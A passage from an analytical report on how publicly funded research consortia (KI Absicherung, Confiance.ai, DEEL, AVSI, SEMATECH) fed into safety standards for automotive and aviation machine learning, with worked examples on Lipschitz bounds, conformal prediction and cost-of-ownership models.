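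| Test results judged as evidence by a safety engineer | Categories of evidence; arguments about the product and about the process | ISO 26262, which already separates product and process arguments |
| Formal description of the input space | Refinement of the input space definition | Unclear |
| Requirements for representative, balanced data | Life cycle for datasets, including a safety analysis | Unclear |

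Seven of the project's twelve safety concerns have a close counterpart among the headings of ISO's August 2024 draft: the specification of the input space, distributional shift, confidence, robustness, explanation of the network's decisions, metrics, and efficiency on the car's own computer. Wrong labels, unrepresentative images and poor separation of training and test data presumably belong in the clause on data, which at about 16 pages is the longest in the published text. The headings refer to "output insufficiencies" and "root cause classes", and none contains the term "safety concern". Any group of specialists listing the weaknesses of neural networks would arrive at most of the same items, so the overlap is weak evidence that one list came from the other.

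The "assurance claim point" is better evidence because it is a more distinctive concept. It marks one link of a safety argument, such as an assumption or a piece of evidence, and leads to a separate argument for trusting that link. The August 2024 draft includes worked examples. Loba and colleagues trace the idea to the Goal Structuring Notation standard and to research by Richard Hawkins, who works at the University of York, and others. The British contribution is therefore easier to demonstrate through shared concepts than the German one.

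The foreword and introduction cite other standards documents but no research project. Any reference to one of the consortium's papers would be in the bibliography, which is included in the paid text but not in ISO's free preview. Such a reference would show that somebody on the committee knew the paper, but it would hardly show that the paper changed a clause.

Dates further limit which German findings could have shaped the standard. BSI's *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the British standards body's copy of the original proposal, already lists deriving requirements, data quality, architecture, tools, testing, and evidence for an assurance argument, all of which became clauses. The proposal preceded the work, so the outline probably existed by September 2021. At that point, KI Absicherung's partners had only just abandoned their original three proof strategies, and Valeo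 didn't work out the final scheme until 2022. That scheme could have influenced how the committee filled in the outline, but not the outline itself. The partners' earlier papers could have influenced both. In 2020, for example, employees of several partners published a joint paper on how to structure the safety argument for a neural network.

The project was probably one of several inputs and is unlikely to have determined the structure. ISO labels all eight annexes "informative", meaning that companies do not have to follow them. These annexes contain some of the closest matches to the project's work, including the STPA example and the argument pattern.

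To settle the question, somebody would have to compare successive drafts with the comments from national committees and identify which comments came from project partners. ISO does not normally publish those comments, but the partners could publish their own, and a ministry could make this a condition of the grant.

### Results that could not have entered

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 rules out many of KI Absicherung's results. ISO states that the document covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning without focusing on the details of any specific method, and gives deep neural networks as an example. The project worked almost entirely on deep neural networks.

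The standard therefore left out the 11 trained detectors, the 12 sets of synthetic data, the code for individual methods, the comparison between a baseline network and one hardened with AugMix, and the descriptions of a particular kind of junction, which were detailed enough to include the probability of sunglasses. It included general methods, at least by name. The August 2024 draft has an annex with nine training measures, including robust learning, confidence calibration and saliency maps (heatmaps), but it covers all nine in about four pages, which is too little to explain when each measure fails.

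The negative results are the most serious omission from the standards. Any company planning a monitor like Bosch's autoencoder would want to know about Valeo's test, but a finding about one design does not fit naturally in a general specification. Definitions, workflows and argument patterns are the easiest results to include in a standard. They made up much of what the consortium wrote, but they are also what a competent committee could most easily have written without it.

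### The revision that began in 2026

Some of the missing detail may still be added to the specification, which ISO has listed as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. The committee had planned to replace it with two new PAS parts but dropped both. One was *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, whose last entry is from 16 March.

The committee is now preparing a series of full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and its registration is dated 7 October 2026. Part 2, proposed to ISO on 3 March 2026, will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, and add examples of applications.

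The working group also started two technical reports on 2 June 2026. DIN describes one in *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and the other in *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. A pedestrian detector would be an obvious use case for the first. Technical reports contain no requirements, so a committee should find it easier to include methods that not everyone is ready to require.

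The current PAS can last until December 2030 at most. If the new parts also take 39 months, they will appear between mid-2029 and early 2030, which leaves little room for delay. Safe AI Engineering, KI Absicherung's successor, ends in February 2028, so its partners should have funding to contribute during most of the drafting, which KI Absicherung's partners did not have.

### PEGASUS, VVM and the competition

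PEGASUS and VVM dealt with whole cars, so they aimed to contribute to other documents. ISO 34502 describes a process for evaluating safety using traffic scenarios. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems, including the safety case. ASAM's OpenX formats store test cases as files. For example, OpenDRIVE describes the layout of a road and OpenSCENARIO describes how traffic moves on it, so two companies can run the same cut-in manoeuvre in different simulators.

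The evidence that PEGASUS and VVM influenced standards is thinner than the evidence for KI Absicherung. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) says that projects such as VVM provide valuable input for standards and regulation, but does not trace any clause to a project. PEGASUS and ISO 34502 both rely on scenarios, but so does the framework from SAKURA, a Japanese project, so the similarity alone does not show that the standard drew on PEGASUS.

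ISO published ISO 34502 in 2022, and VVM's partners presented their results in early 2024, so only PEGASUS or unfinished VVM work could have influenced the first edition. ISO/TS 5083 appeared in 2025, late enough for VVM's results to have influenced it. But according to Cieslik and colleagues, it developed from an earlier ISO report, and the planned pattern for its safety case followed recommendations that the German government's ethics commission made in 2017. They connect this pattern with a "positive risk balance", which means that automated cars should do statistically better than human drivers. At least some German influence on this document therefore came from a commission rather than a research consortium.

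KI Absicherung's partners intended to give their results to ASAM, and they also used ASAM's existing work. For example, Nagel shows the junction that Valeo supplied for the project in a simplified view based on OpenDRIVE, an ASAM format.

The clearest explicit reuse of VVM's framework is outside the standards. Loba and colleagues used it as the main model for a safety argument for automated trucks driving between logistics centres, adapting and extending it to meet ten requirements of their own. MAN and TÜV SÜD were involved, so a manufacturer and an assessor have both worked with the framework without waiting for a standard.

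Other countries had their own candidates, most of which Cieslik and colleagues describe:

| Country | Contribution | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | SAKURA, which the economy ministry funded, on disturbances in traffic, perception and vehicle motion | Part of the international discussion on scenarios |
| Japan | Model of a "competent and careful" human driver | Annex to UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping |
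| Britain | CertiCAV, a safety framework for the Department for Transport | Part of the international discussion on safety arguments |
| Britain | Assurance claim points | Annex to the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 |
| United States | Intel's mathematical model of safe distances and duty of care | IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions in such models |
| United States | Aurora's published safety case framework | Available for other companies to copy |

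The Japanese driver model separates accidents that a careful driver could have prevented from those that nobody could. It is the best example of demonstrable influence because the UN regulation contains the model itself. A specific model is much easier to trace than a framework, whose ideas a committee can use without showing where they came from. The German projects may therefore have had more influence than anyone can now prove.

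British and American experts also took part directly. BSI (2022) lists ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 among the projects in which it represents British interests. In January 2025, a month after ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, BSI published a guide to using it, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). Slides from SoS-VO (2024), an American research network on computer security, mention work on both ISO documents and on deep-learning guidelines from USCAR, the joint research organisation of the large American carmakers. The committee therefore drew on at least one other research consortium of competitors.

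### Who can afford to sit on a committee

One objection to this route is that it favours large companies. European law calls for consumer groups and other public-interest organisations to have an adequate role in standards work, but Civic Coding (2024), a German network for AI that serves the common good, considers that they seldom have one in practice. Such organisations can rarely pay for staff to spend several years on committees, and many observers think too few of them take part in AI standards.

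A consortium could make the imbalance worse. Its members arrive with shared terms, an agreed method, and test results that nobody else can check. Public money has paid for part of this preparation. If five companies from the same project attend a national meeting, they can present that project's view as general expert opinion.

Public-interest groups do have some representation. In another 2024 publication, Civic Coding describes how the consumer council at DIN sends paid experts and volunteers to AI committees, where they comment on drafts and defend their own proposals. However, its examples are committees on the quality and trustworthiness of AI in general, not the committee for road vehicles.

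Perhaps the better reply is that consortium members are rivals and have reasons to block a rule that suits only one of them. The German position then has to win support from Japanese, British and American experts who have their own frameworks. A single company is therefore unlikely to be able to dictate the text. These checks do less to protect pedestrians, because carmakers in every country share an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet. Without a consortium, the large manufacturers would still be on the committee, but their evidence would be private instead of partly published, and fewer universities would sit beside them.

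The timetable supports the objection more than the replies do. The committee needed almost 30 months after KI Absicherung's grant ended, and a large supplier can fund that time far more easily than a start-up or a university chair. Reading the resulting document also costs 227 Swiss francs.

Public programmes can bring in more people. DIN reports that Germany's roadmap for AI standards introduced 181 AI specialists to standards work, 40 of them to serve on committees. These figures don't show how long the specialists stayed or whether they changed any text. A ministry that wants its projects to influence standards could set aside part of each grant for committee work after the research ends, and let universities and consumer groups apply for that money too.

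## Two French programmes, Confiance.ai and DEEL

France funded its own research on AI assurance in the same years. Confiance.ai (2021 to 2024; *confiance* means "trust") brought together companies from several industries to write a general method for building AI into critical systems. Some of its partners later founded an association to maintain the results. DEEL ("Dependable and Explainable Learning") began in Toulouse in 2018. Its partners work on machine learning that an authority could certify, mainly for aircraft.

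### Thirteen founders and 45 million euros

Nine of Confiance.ai's thirteen founders were companies: Air Liquide (industrial gases), Airbus, Atos, Naval Group (warships), Renault, Safran (aircraft engines), Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were the research organisations CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, and IRT SystemX ran the programme. Laboratories, start-ups and more companies joined through open calls. By March 2024 the programme had nearly fifty partners, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024).

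The programme had a total budget of 45 million euros for 2021 to 2024, according to a July 2021 report by ActuIA, a French magazine on AI. The other published figure, 30 million, appears in the same report and is the transport minister's figure for the contribution from the state's Future Investment Programme. The state therefore paid two thirds, compared with 47 per cent in KI Absicherung, and the partners presumably covered the other 15 million. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) supports this by naming the government and major industrial companies as the funders, but it gives no breakdown.

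Few of the nine companies compete directly. Atos and Sopra Steria both sell IT services, and Thales and Safran overlap in aircraft electronics, but Air Liquide and Naval Group, for example, do not compete. The German ministry recommends this kind of partnership in its leaflet because it makes trust easier. Because so few of the partners are rivals, Confiance.ai is weaker evidence than KI Absicherung on what direct rivals will share. The partners also had no common test object like the pedestrian detector. They brought about a dozen problems of their own, from predictive maintenance to automated landing, and the method had to fit all of them.

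### A weld, from specification to monitoring

Renault had already shown that it was feasible for a system to judge from camera images whether the welds on a car body are sound, but its quality managers were reluctant to use the system at stations where a person checks the welds, especially the critical ones. They wanted grounds for confidence in it, so Renault's problem was more about assurance than technology.

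The programme's engineering method covers the whole life of such a system. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), a paper from the first year, divides the work into six steps. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Example for the weld inspector |
|---|---|
| Specify the domain | State which welds, cameras and lighting the system covers, and how many bad welds it may let through |
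| Prepare the data | Collect images of good and bad welds, have inspectors label them, and check that rare defects are included |
| Design the algorithm | Choose a network that can answer "unsure", so that a person takes a look |
| Implement it | Check that the network gives the same answers on the factory computer as in the laboratory |
| Evaluate it | Blur and darken the test images; check that the network reacts to the weld and not to the background |
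| Deploy and monitor it | Compare new images with the training images, and raise an alarm if they drift apart |

A hypothetical example shows why the last step is necessary. Suppose a line makes 10,000 welds a day, of which 100 are bad. The network flags 95 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the 9,900 good ones, or 198. Inspectors then look at 293 welds instead of 10,000, and 5 bad ones get through. If someone knocks the camera and the network then catches only 70 bad welds a day, 30 get through. But the number of flagged welds falls only from 293 to 268, which staff could easily mistake for a normal day with fewer bad welds. A monitor that checks the images is more likely to detect the problem.

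Renault's system was the first on which the partners evaluated the method from end to end. They applied the programme's components for robustness, explanation and monitoring, which IRT SystemX considers well suited to the task. However, IRT SystemX reports no scores and does not say whether the quality managers changed their minds, which would have been the best evidence that the method works.

A large European carmaker supplied the images for a later contest on weld inspection. The European Trustworthy AI Association reports that outside researchers made more than a thousand submissions over a few months, and that the best "trust score" rose from 30 to 85. The sponsor chooses which qualities count towards this score and how to measure them. That makes sense for a carmaker that knows its own factory, but a single total can hide a serious weakness. With four equally weighted qualities, a system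 that scores 100 on three and 40 on robustness also reaches 85, so a safety argument would need a minimum score for each quality.

Air Liquide counts its gas bottles automatically from images, but the counts went wrong in rain, in snow and at night. The company used generative AI to remove the droplets and snowflakes and turn night scenes into day, rather than retraining the counting model, and precision rose above 98 per cent. This saves a lot of labelling, but it moves part of the assurance problem to the generative model, which can paint over a real bottle or draw one that isn't there. Such errors are minor in a stock count but could be fatal in a pedestrian detector.

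### After the money ended

The programme ended in September 2024. Six months earlier, its partners had announced that they would create a permanent body. IRT SystemX, Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales led a further year of preparation, which the state partly funded. The European Trustworthy AI Association was founded in Brussels as a non-profit in September 2025. By then more than 30 organisations had joined, including laboratories from eight countries.

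The association inherited an end-to-end method, more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools, and it is releasing the method and the software under open-source licences. Members share maintenance costs, and the association offers training and expert support.

An open licence allows anyone to repair a tool but obliges no one to. In its preparatory year the association delivered about 30 open-source releases. Even if each release was of a different tool, about 20 of the 50 tools had none that year, unless the association counts "products" and "tools" differently. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (June 2026) described the association as maintaining the method and its components, but did not list the components. The evidence for individual tools is older. In 2023 CEA-List, a CEA institute, presented AIMOS, which automates reliability tests and came out of Confiance.ai. In 2024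 it presented CAISAR, an open-source environment for specifying and verifying AI systems. Both presumably depend more on CEA-List's interest in them than on the association.

Companies that compete to sell AI assurance services have a reason to maintain the free methods those services use. ActuIA reports that Airbus Protect offers tools for complying with regulation, that Sopra Steria helps customers put trustworthy AI into production, and that the partners planned a start-up to sell software for managing AI components. A specialised master's degree trains engineers in the subject.

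The car industry's commitment is less certain. Five of the nine founding companies led the preparatory year and four are in the successor research project, but neither group includes Renault or Valeo. The two may still be ordinary members of the association. But if the car industry, which supplied the main test case, has lost interest, the method will probably shift towards defence and aviation, where the remaining companies do much of their business.

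That successor project, CSIA ("Trust in AI Systems"), is much smaller. IRT SystemX announced it in June 2026 with nine partners: Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales, the small firms Octopize and Safenai, the aerospace laboratory ONERA, Paris-Saclay University and IRT SystemX itself. It will run for 48 months and test its methods on about ten use cases. One is a chatbot that answers questions about past flights. Others concern the order in which aircraft use a runway and the routes of ships.

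CSIA deals with generative AI and with hybrids of neural networks and physical models, so the partners have to extend the method. Its first step, specifying the domain, is difficult for a chatbot because users can type anything, whereas an engineer can write down which welds a camera will see. The partners want to add tools for describing a system's intended purpose and operational design domain, and to pass their results on to the association. They have four years for this, which is a long time in generative AI. The association compares its work to Sisyphus's because each new technique brings new uses and new problems of trust.

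KI Absicherung also sorted its results carefully and decided who could have them, yet its dataset is hard to find today. Confiance.ai's partners planned the handover while they still had staff on the project, and public money paid for the transition. This planning and funding seem to have mattered more than the quality of the results. The association's summary has no figures on use by engineering teams outside its membership, so evidence that the methods have spread is still missing.

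### DEEL's white paper on certification

DEEL is a joint effort of Toulouse and Quebec. According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*, work began in September 2018 in France and May 2019 in Quebec. The first phase, which ran until 2023, had a budget of 30 million euros and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. It produced over 80 publications and eight software libraries, six of them open source, according to IRT Saint Exupéry. The partners also made more than 100 deliveries to the industrial members, so much of the output probably stayed within the consortium.

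The best-known publication is the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The working group behind it included Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, Continental, the railway operator SNCF and the French defence procurement agency. Data scientists and mathematicians from DEEL's research team, which works in one place, joined these organisations' representatives at the meetings. KI Absicherung had to invent the "safety buddy" to get the same two groups talking.

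According to the group, machine learning is hard to certify mainly because learning is probabilistic and the resulting system's behaviour depends more on data than on instructions. The group considered only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and it left out cybersecurity. Within these limits, it found seven main challenges.

| Challenge | Question about a network that finds the runway in a camera image |
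|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | How often will it overlook a runway, and how certain is that figure? |
| Resilience | What does the aircraft do when it overlooks one? |
| Specifiability | How can anyone write down what a runway looks like? |
| Data quality and representativeness | Do the images include runways under snow? |
| Explainability | Why did the network take a motorway for a runway? |
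| Robustness | Can a small change to the image alter the answer? |
| Verifiability | Can anyone prove a property for all permitted images, and not just for those in the test? |

Most of these overlap with KI Absicherung's twelve safety concerns. Verifiability has no counterpart there. It reflects aviation practice, where engineers expect to show that every requirement has been met. Delseny and colleagues mostly describe the problem and do not offer a finished certification method. They call the paper a snapshot of work in progress.

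### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

One of DEEL's open-source libraries, deel-lip, deals with robustness. It trains networks whose output cannot change faster than a known rate. In mathematical terms, a function *f* has a Lipschitz constant of at most *L* if, for any two images *x* and *y*,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *y*‖.

The distance ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. Suppose the network gives a positive score for "runway" and a negative one for "no runway", and that *L* is 1. If an image scores 0.6, the score has to fall by at least 0.6 before the answer changes, so the image has to change by a distance of at least 0.6. No smaller change, random or deliberate, can change the network's answer, whereas an ordinary test covers only the changes that somebody tried.

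Ordinary networks can have very large constants, because the constants of their layers multiply. If each of five layers can stretch distances threefold, *L* may be as high as 3⁵, or 243. Even a score of 10 would then guarantee stability only up to a distance of 10 / 243, or about 0.04.

deel-lip rescales the weights during training so that no layer stretches anything. Take a very simple layer that multiplies one number by 2 and another by 0.5. Dividing both factors by 2 gives 1 and 0.25, which is safe, but after five such layers the second number has shrunk to about a thousandth of its size and the network can hardly use it. The library therefore also pushes the factors towards 1, so that information gets through.

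The guarantee's usefulness depends on the disturbance. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, the score of 0.6 protects against a large change, up to 0.6, in any single pixel. But if the whole image becomes brighter by an amount *d*, the distance is √(10,000 × *d*²), or 100*d*, so the guarantee ends at *d* = 0.006. A thin cloud changes the light by far more than 0.6 per cent. The bound is therefore useful against sensor noise and subtle attacks but nearly useless against weather. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the network misclassifies an image, it will give the same wrong answer for every image within the guaranteed distance.

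Dividing all scores by a constant lowers *L* without changing any answers, but the scores shrink by the same factor, so the guaranteed distances stay the same. To increase those distances, the developers have to train the network to keep its scores far from zero while *L* stays at 1, which usually reduces accuracy.

Another DEEL library, Puncc, implements conformal prediction, which uses a network's past errors to set a margin of error for its new estimates. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the runway. Engineers run it on 99 images it has not seen in training and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 95 per cent confidence, they take the error at position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 40 metres, they add a margin of plus or minus 40 metres to each new estimate, and the true distance will lie within that margin at least 95 per cent of the time. The method works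 for any network, but a less accurate one gets a wider margin.

The method assumes that new images come from the same conditions as the 99. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the margin may fail much more often at night if night landings are rare. Aviation needs far more than 95 per cent. To limit failures to one in 100,000, engineers would need at least 99,999 images for this step alone, and the margin would then be the largest error among them.

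### What the aircraft makers wrote together

Aircraft manufacturers had started work on the same questions without a government programme. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) is a research cooperative at Texas A&M University whose members share the cost of projects. Its machine learning project brought together Airbus, Boeing, Embraer, Saab, Thales, Honeywell, GE Aviation and Collins Aerospace, along with NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of these companies are direct competitors, and the FAA took part from the start.

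The resulting *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) is a study on paper. The members searched the literature and found plenty on AI but little on assuring its safety. They then worked out a development process and examined whether a simple monitor could make an unproven network safe to use. The monitor watches for unsafe behaviour and switches to a conventional backup when it detects any. Redman and colleagues conclude that this arrangement can be safe enough if the monitor reacts in time.

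A monitor works only if there is something it can check. For a network that classifies obstacles, nobody knows how to tell in flight whether a classification is wrong. Running two or three networks and letting them vote doesn't solve this, because it is unclear how to make them independent enough. A monitor can, however, check whether the aircraft is keeping a safe distance from everything around it. This doesn't show whether the network is right, but it prevents the harm an error could cause. Monitoring also requires a backup that can do the network's job, but the functions for which the industry most wants machine learning are often those that conventional software cannot perform.

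The members intentionally avoided the details of specific implementations, which is probably one reason they could agree to publish. AVSI planned a follow-on project on worked examples for July 2020 to August 2021, but its *AFE 89* still lists the project as "in development" with its cost undecided, so it may never have started.

### The draft standard for aircraft

Aviation's existing software standards require engineers to trace each line of code to a requirement and to show that their tests have exercised all the code. The second check is worthless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

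Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation, has been writing a new standard. SAE's G-34 committee calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE's Working Group 114 calls it ED-324. The standard extends the V-model into a W. Engineers follow one V to define, train and verify the model, then a second to install it on the aircraft's computers and test it there. The two Vs are separate because a model that passed on a powerful training computer may behave slightly differently on a small one in the aircraft.

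Aviation grades functions from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The first edition of the standard will cover only levels C and below, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It will also cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. Delseny and colleagues had considered all levels, so the standard will not address the full problem that DEEL set out to solve.

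Progress has been slow. An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

The link from research to standard is easier to document here than for KI Absicherung and ISO/PAS 8800. Bezzecchi and colleagues name DEEL's white paper as one of three sources the committee considered for its basic concepts, along with guidance from the University of York and an American standard for autonomous products. Some members of DEEL's working group also sat on the EUROCAE group. AVSI's David Redman edits the draft standard, and the committee's secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, contributed to the AVSI report. However, Louis Fabre of Airbus, who co-wrote the account that credits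 the white paper, had also reviewed it, and nobody has traced a particular clause to DEEL. The W also appears in guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), so the idea could have come from several sources.

Without waiting for the committee, EASA has published "concept papers" that set out the evidence it expects from applicants. Their central idea is "learning assurance", which means showing that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on new data. The second issue, from March 2024, covered AI that assists or works with people. A proposed third issue of June 2026 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). EASA also managed a two-year study of practical methods by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the start-up Numalis. One aim was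 to find out how applicants can quantify a model's ability to generalise, as EASA's guidance requires.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be enough. Collins therefore had a route to approval before any joint standard existed. The FAA also thinks that the draft focuses too much on how a model is developed and too little on testing the finished one. In its view, applicants should state requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes, then prove that the installed model meets them. A Lipschitz bound is evidence of this kind, so DEEL's software may suit the American approach.

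### French input to AI Act standards

The EU's AI Act states its requirements for "high-risk" systems in general terms, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working out the details. It is unclear how much Confiance.ai has contributed to this work. IRT SystemX says the programme produced taxonomies, methods and tools for putting the Act into practice, and that the institute itself played a key role in developing European standards. The association has a working group that organises contributions to ISO, CEN and CENELEC. None of these accounts names a standard that contains the programme's work, and they all come from participants. A separate 2022 agreement with VDE, the German electrotechnical association, was meant to lead to a Franco-German label for responsible AI that companies could adopt voluntarily.

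DEEL's contribution takes another route, because the Act leaves the detailed rules for aircraft to aviation law. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications that adapt the Act's high-risk requirements to aviation, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them in particular fields. If EASA accepts ED-324 as a way to meet these rules, some of DEEL's analysis will reach European regulation without passing through CEN or CENELEC. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA mainly worried that ED-324 would not be ready in time for this rulemaking, and the target date has since slipped by another six months.

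## SEMATECH and the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium

Confiance.ai and DEEL are too recent for anyone to have measured the spread of their methods. Two consortia outside AI have longer records. SEMATECH (semiconductor manufacturing technology) brought American chip makers together from 1987, and economists have estimated how it changed their research spending. In the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, drug companies pool data on laboratory tests for toxicity, and regulators have formally ruled on some of those tests.

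### Why SEMATECH turned from chips to machines

Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH because Japanese rivals were taking their market. It spent about 200 million dollars a year. The Defense Department, which worried about relying on foreign chips, paid just under half. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of 1 million dollars and a maximum of 15 million. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that about 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months.

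The founders planned to spend more than 80 per cent of the budget in-house, mainly on a factory for developing and demonstrating advanced production processes. According to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, they changed course because a 1989 internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers. The suppliers might not have survived that, which would have left members dependent on machines from the country they were competing with.

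SEMATECH increased its spending on projects with equipment makers from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. It dropped its work on testing and packaging finished chips, and by 1992 was using only about 60 per cent of its factory's capacity. GAO concluded that SEMATECH would have directed money to suppliers sooner if it had studied them carefully at the start, and that a cheaper factory might have been enough.

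The consortium also tried to change how members treated their suppliers, whom they had traditionally kept at arm's length. Under guidelines from June 1990, members agreed to share their plans with key suppliers and to tell them how the suppliers' machines performed over the long term, including any recurring faults. Executives at 23 of the 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed said relations had improved. In many cases, members also discovered that they had been guarding trade secrets similar to each other's and struggling with similar problems.

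Some members had joined for the original programme. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris did the same a year later. They complained that SEMATECH was handing out grants to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

### How SEMATECH qualified a machine

Chip makers had been duplicating one another's tests of new machines, so SEMATECH wrote a standard procedure. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) describes its main elements. For a machine that deposits metal on silicon wafers, it might work like this (the figures are invented):

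1. Engineers specify what the machine must do, for example deposit a layer whose thickness varies by no more than 2 per cent.
2. The supplier delivers a machine to SEMATECH.
3. Engineers run a designed experiment to find the best settings. They try high and low values of temperature, pressure and gas flow in all eight combinations. This can reveal that the best temperature depends on the pressure, which they could miss by changing one setting at a time.
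4. They leave the machine running at those settings in a "marathon run" and record breakdowns, drift and ruined wafers.
5. They compare the results with the specification and tell the supplier what to improve.

The marathon run matters because short tests rarely catch occasional faults. A machine that breaks down on average once every 200 hours has an 89 per cent chance of getting through a 24-hour test without a breakdown but less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 hours. For some projects, members also installed the machine on their own production lines.

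A second shared method, the cost-of-ownership model, combined a machine's price with its running costs and the wafers it ruins. Suppose two machines each process 50,000 wafers a year, worth 500 dollars apiece:

| Yearly cost | Cheaper machine | Dearer machine |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, spread over five years | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Running costs | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Ruined wafers (2 per cent and 1 per cent) | $500,000 | $250,000 |
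| Total | $1,200,000 | $1,150,000 |

A more expensive machine can be the better buy if it produces fewer defective wafers. Texas Instruments told GAO that defective wafers often cost far more than buying and running the equipment. At least 8 of the 13 SEMATECH members that answered GAO's questions had adopted the model, and more than 100 suppliers had asked for the software.

These are assurance methods in much the same sense as a test set for a pedestrian detector, and companies adopted them faster than anything from the German AI projects. But SEMATECH had an easier task, because a factory can control its materials and settings in a way that nobody can control what appears in front of a car. The users were also the suppliers' customers, so suppliers had an obvious reason to accept their test.

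The market research firm VLSI Research credits SEMATECH with helping American factories catch up. Between 1986 and 1991, the share of working chips on a wafer rose from 60 to 84 per cent in the United States and from 75 to 93 per cent in Japan, so the gap narrowed from 15 points to 9. Equipment downtime, customers' main complaint for 15 years, fell to sixth place. But Irwin and Klenow point out that the industry was also helped in those years by a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

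### Did members spend less on research?

To separate SEMATECH's effect from these influences, Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies. Their sample had 71 firms, six of them members, with accounts from 1970 to 1993. The averages below show research spending as a percentage of sales.

| | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5 | 11.4 | +0.9 |
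| Non-members | 7.4 | 11.3 | +3.9 |

Part of the difference could reflect new firms that spent heavily on research from the start, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each firm's usual spending, its spending in the previous year, its age, and industry-wide conditions in each year. After these adjustments, membership was associated with a drop of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. They took 1.4 points as typical. The members in the sample had sales of 20.7 billion dollars in 1991, so a 1.4-point drop is roughly 300 million dollars a year, more than SEMATECH's whole budget.

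Irwin and Klenow regard the fall in research spending as a gain in efficiency. If fourteen companies each test the same new machine, thirteen of the tests are largely wasted. Irwin and Klenow had also considered whether SEMATECH would commit its members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, but then spending should have risen. They conclude that members mainly saved money by sharing, and that this gives no reason for a subsidy, because companies would want such savings anyway.

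Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, went back to the same data and found serious problems:

- The published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets.
- One of the estimates that Irwin and Klenow had published as a fall of 1.04 points was really a fall of 0.01 points.
- Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making chips, and another ten designed chips but did not manufacture them.
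- All six members belonged to a group of eleven manufacturers with a broad range of products, which left only five close comparisons.

When Flamm and Wang kept only the broad manufacturers, most estimates still showed a fall, but none was statistically significant. They then added 46 firms and five more years of data. The estimates from this larger sample ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5 points, depending on the firms included and the method.

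They also dispute the reasoning about subsidies. Suppose two companies need the same preliminary research, costing 30 million dollars, before each can start its own 20-million-dollar project, which would earn 40 million. Alone, each would have to spend 50 million to earn 40 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends 35 million and makes a profit. Sharing raises their total research spending from nothing to 70 million dollars. A change in total spending therefore can't show what kind of research a consortium did.

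Flamm and Wang still think that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. That seems a fair reading, but the $300 million figure is too fragile to use as a measure of what a consortium saves.

### Outsiders, and the end of the subsidy

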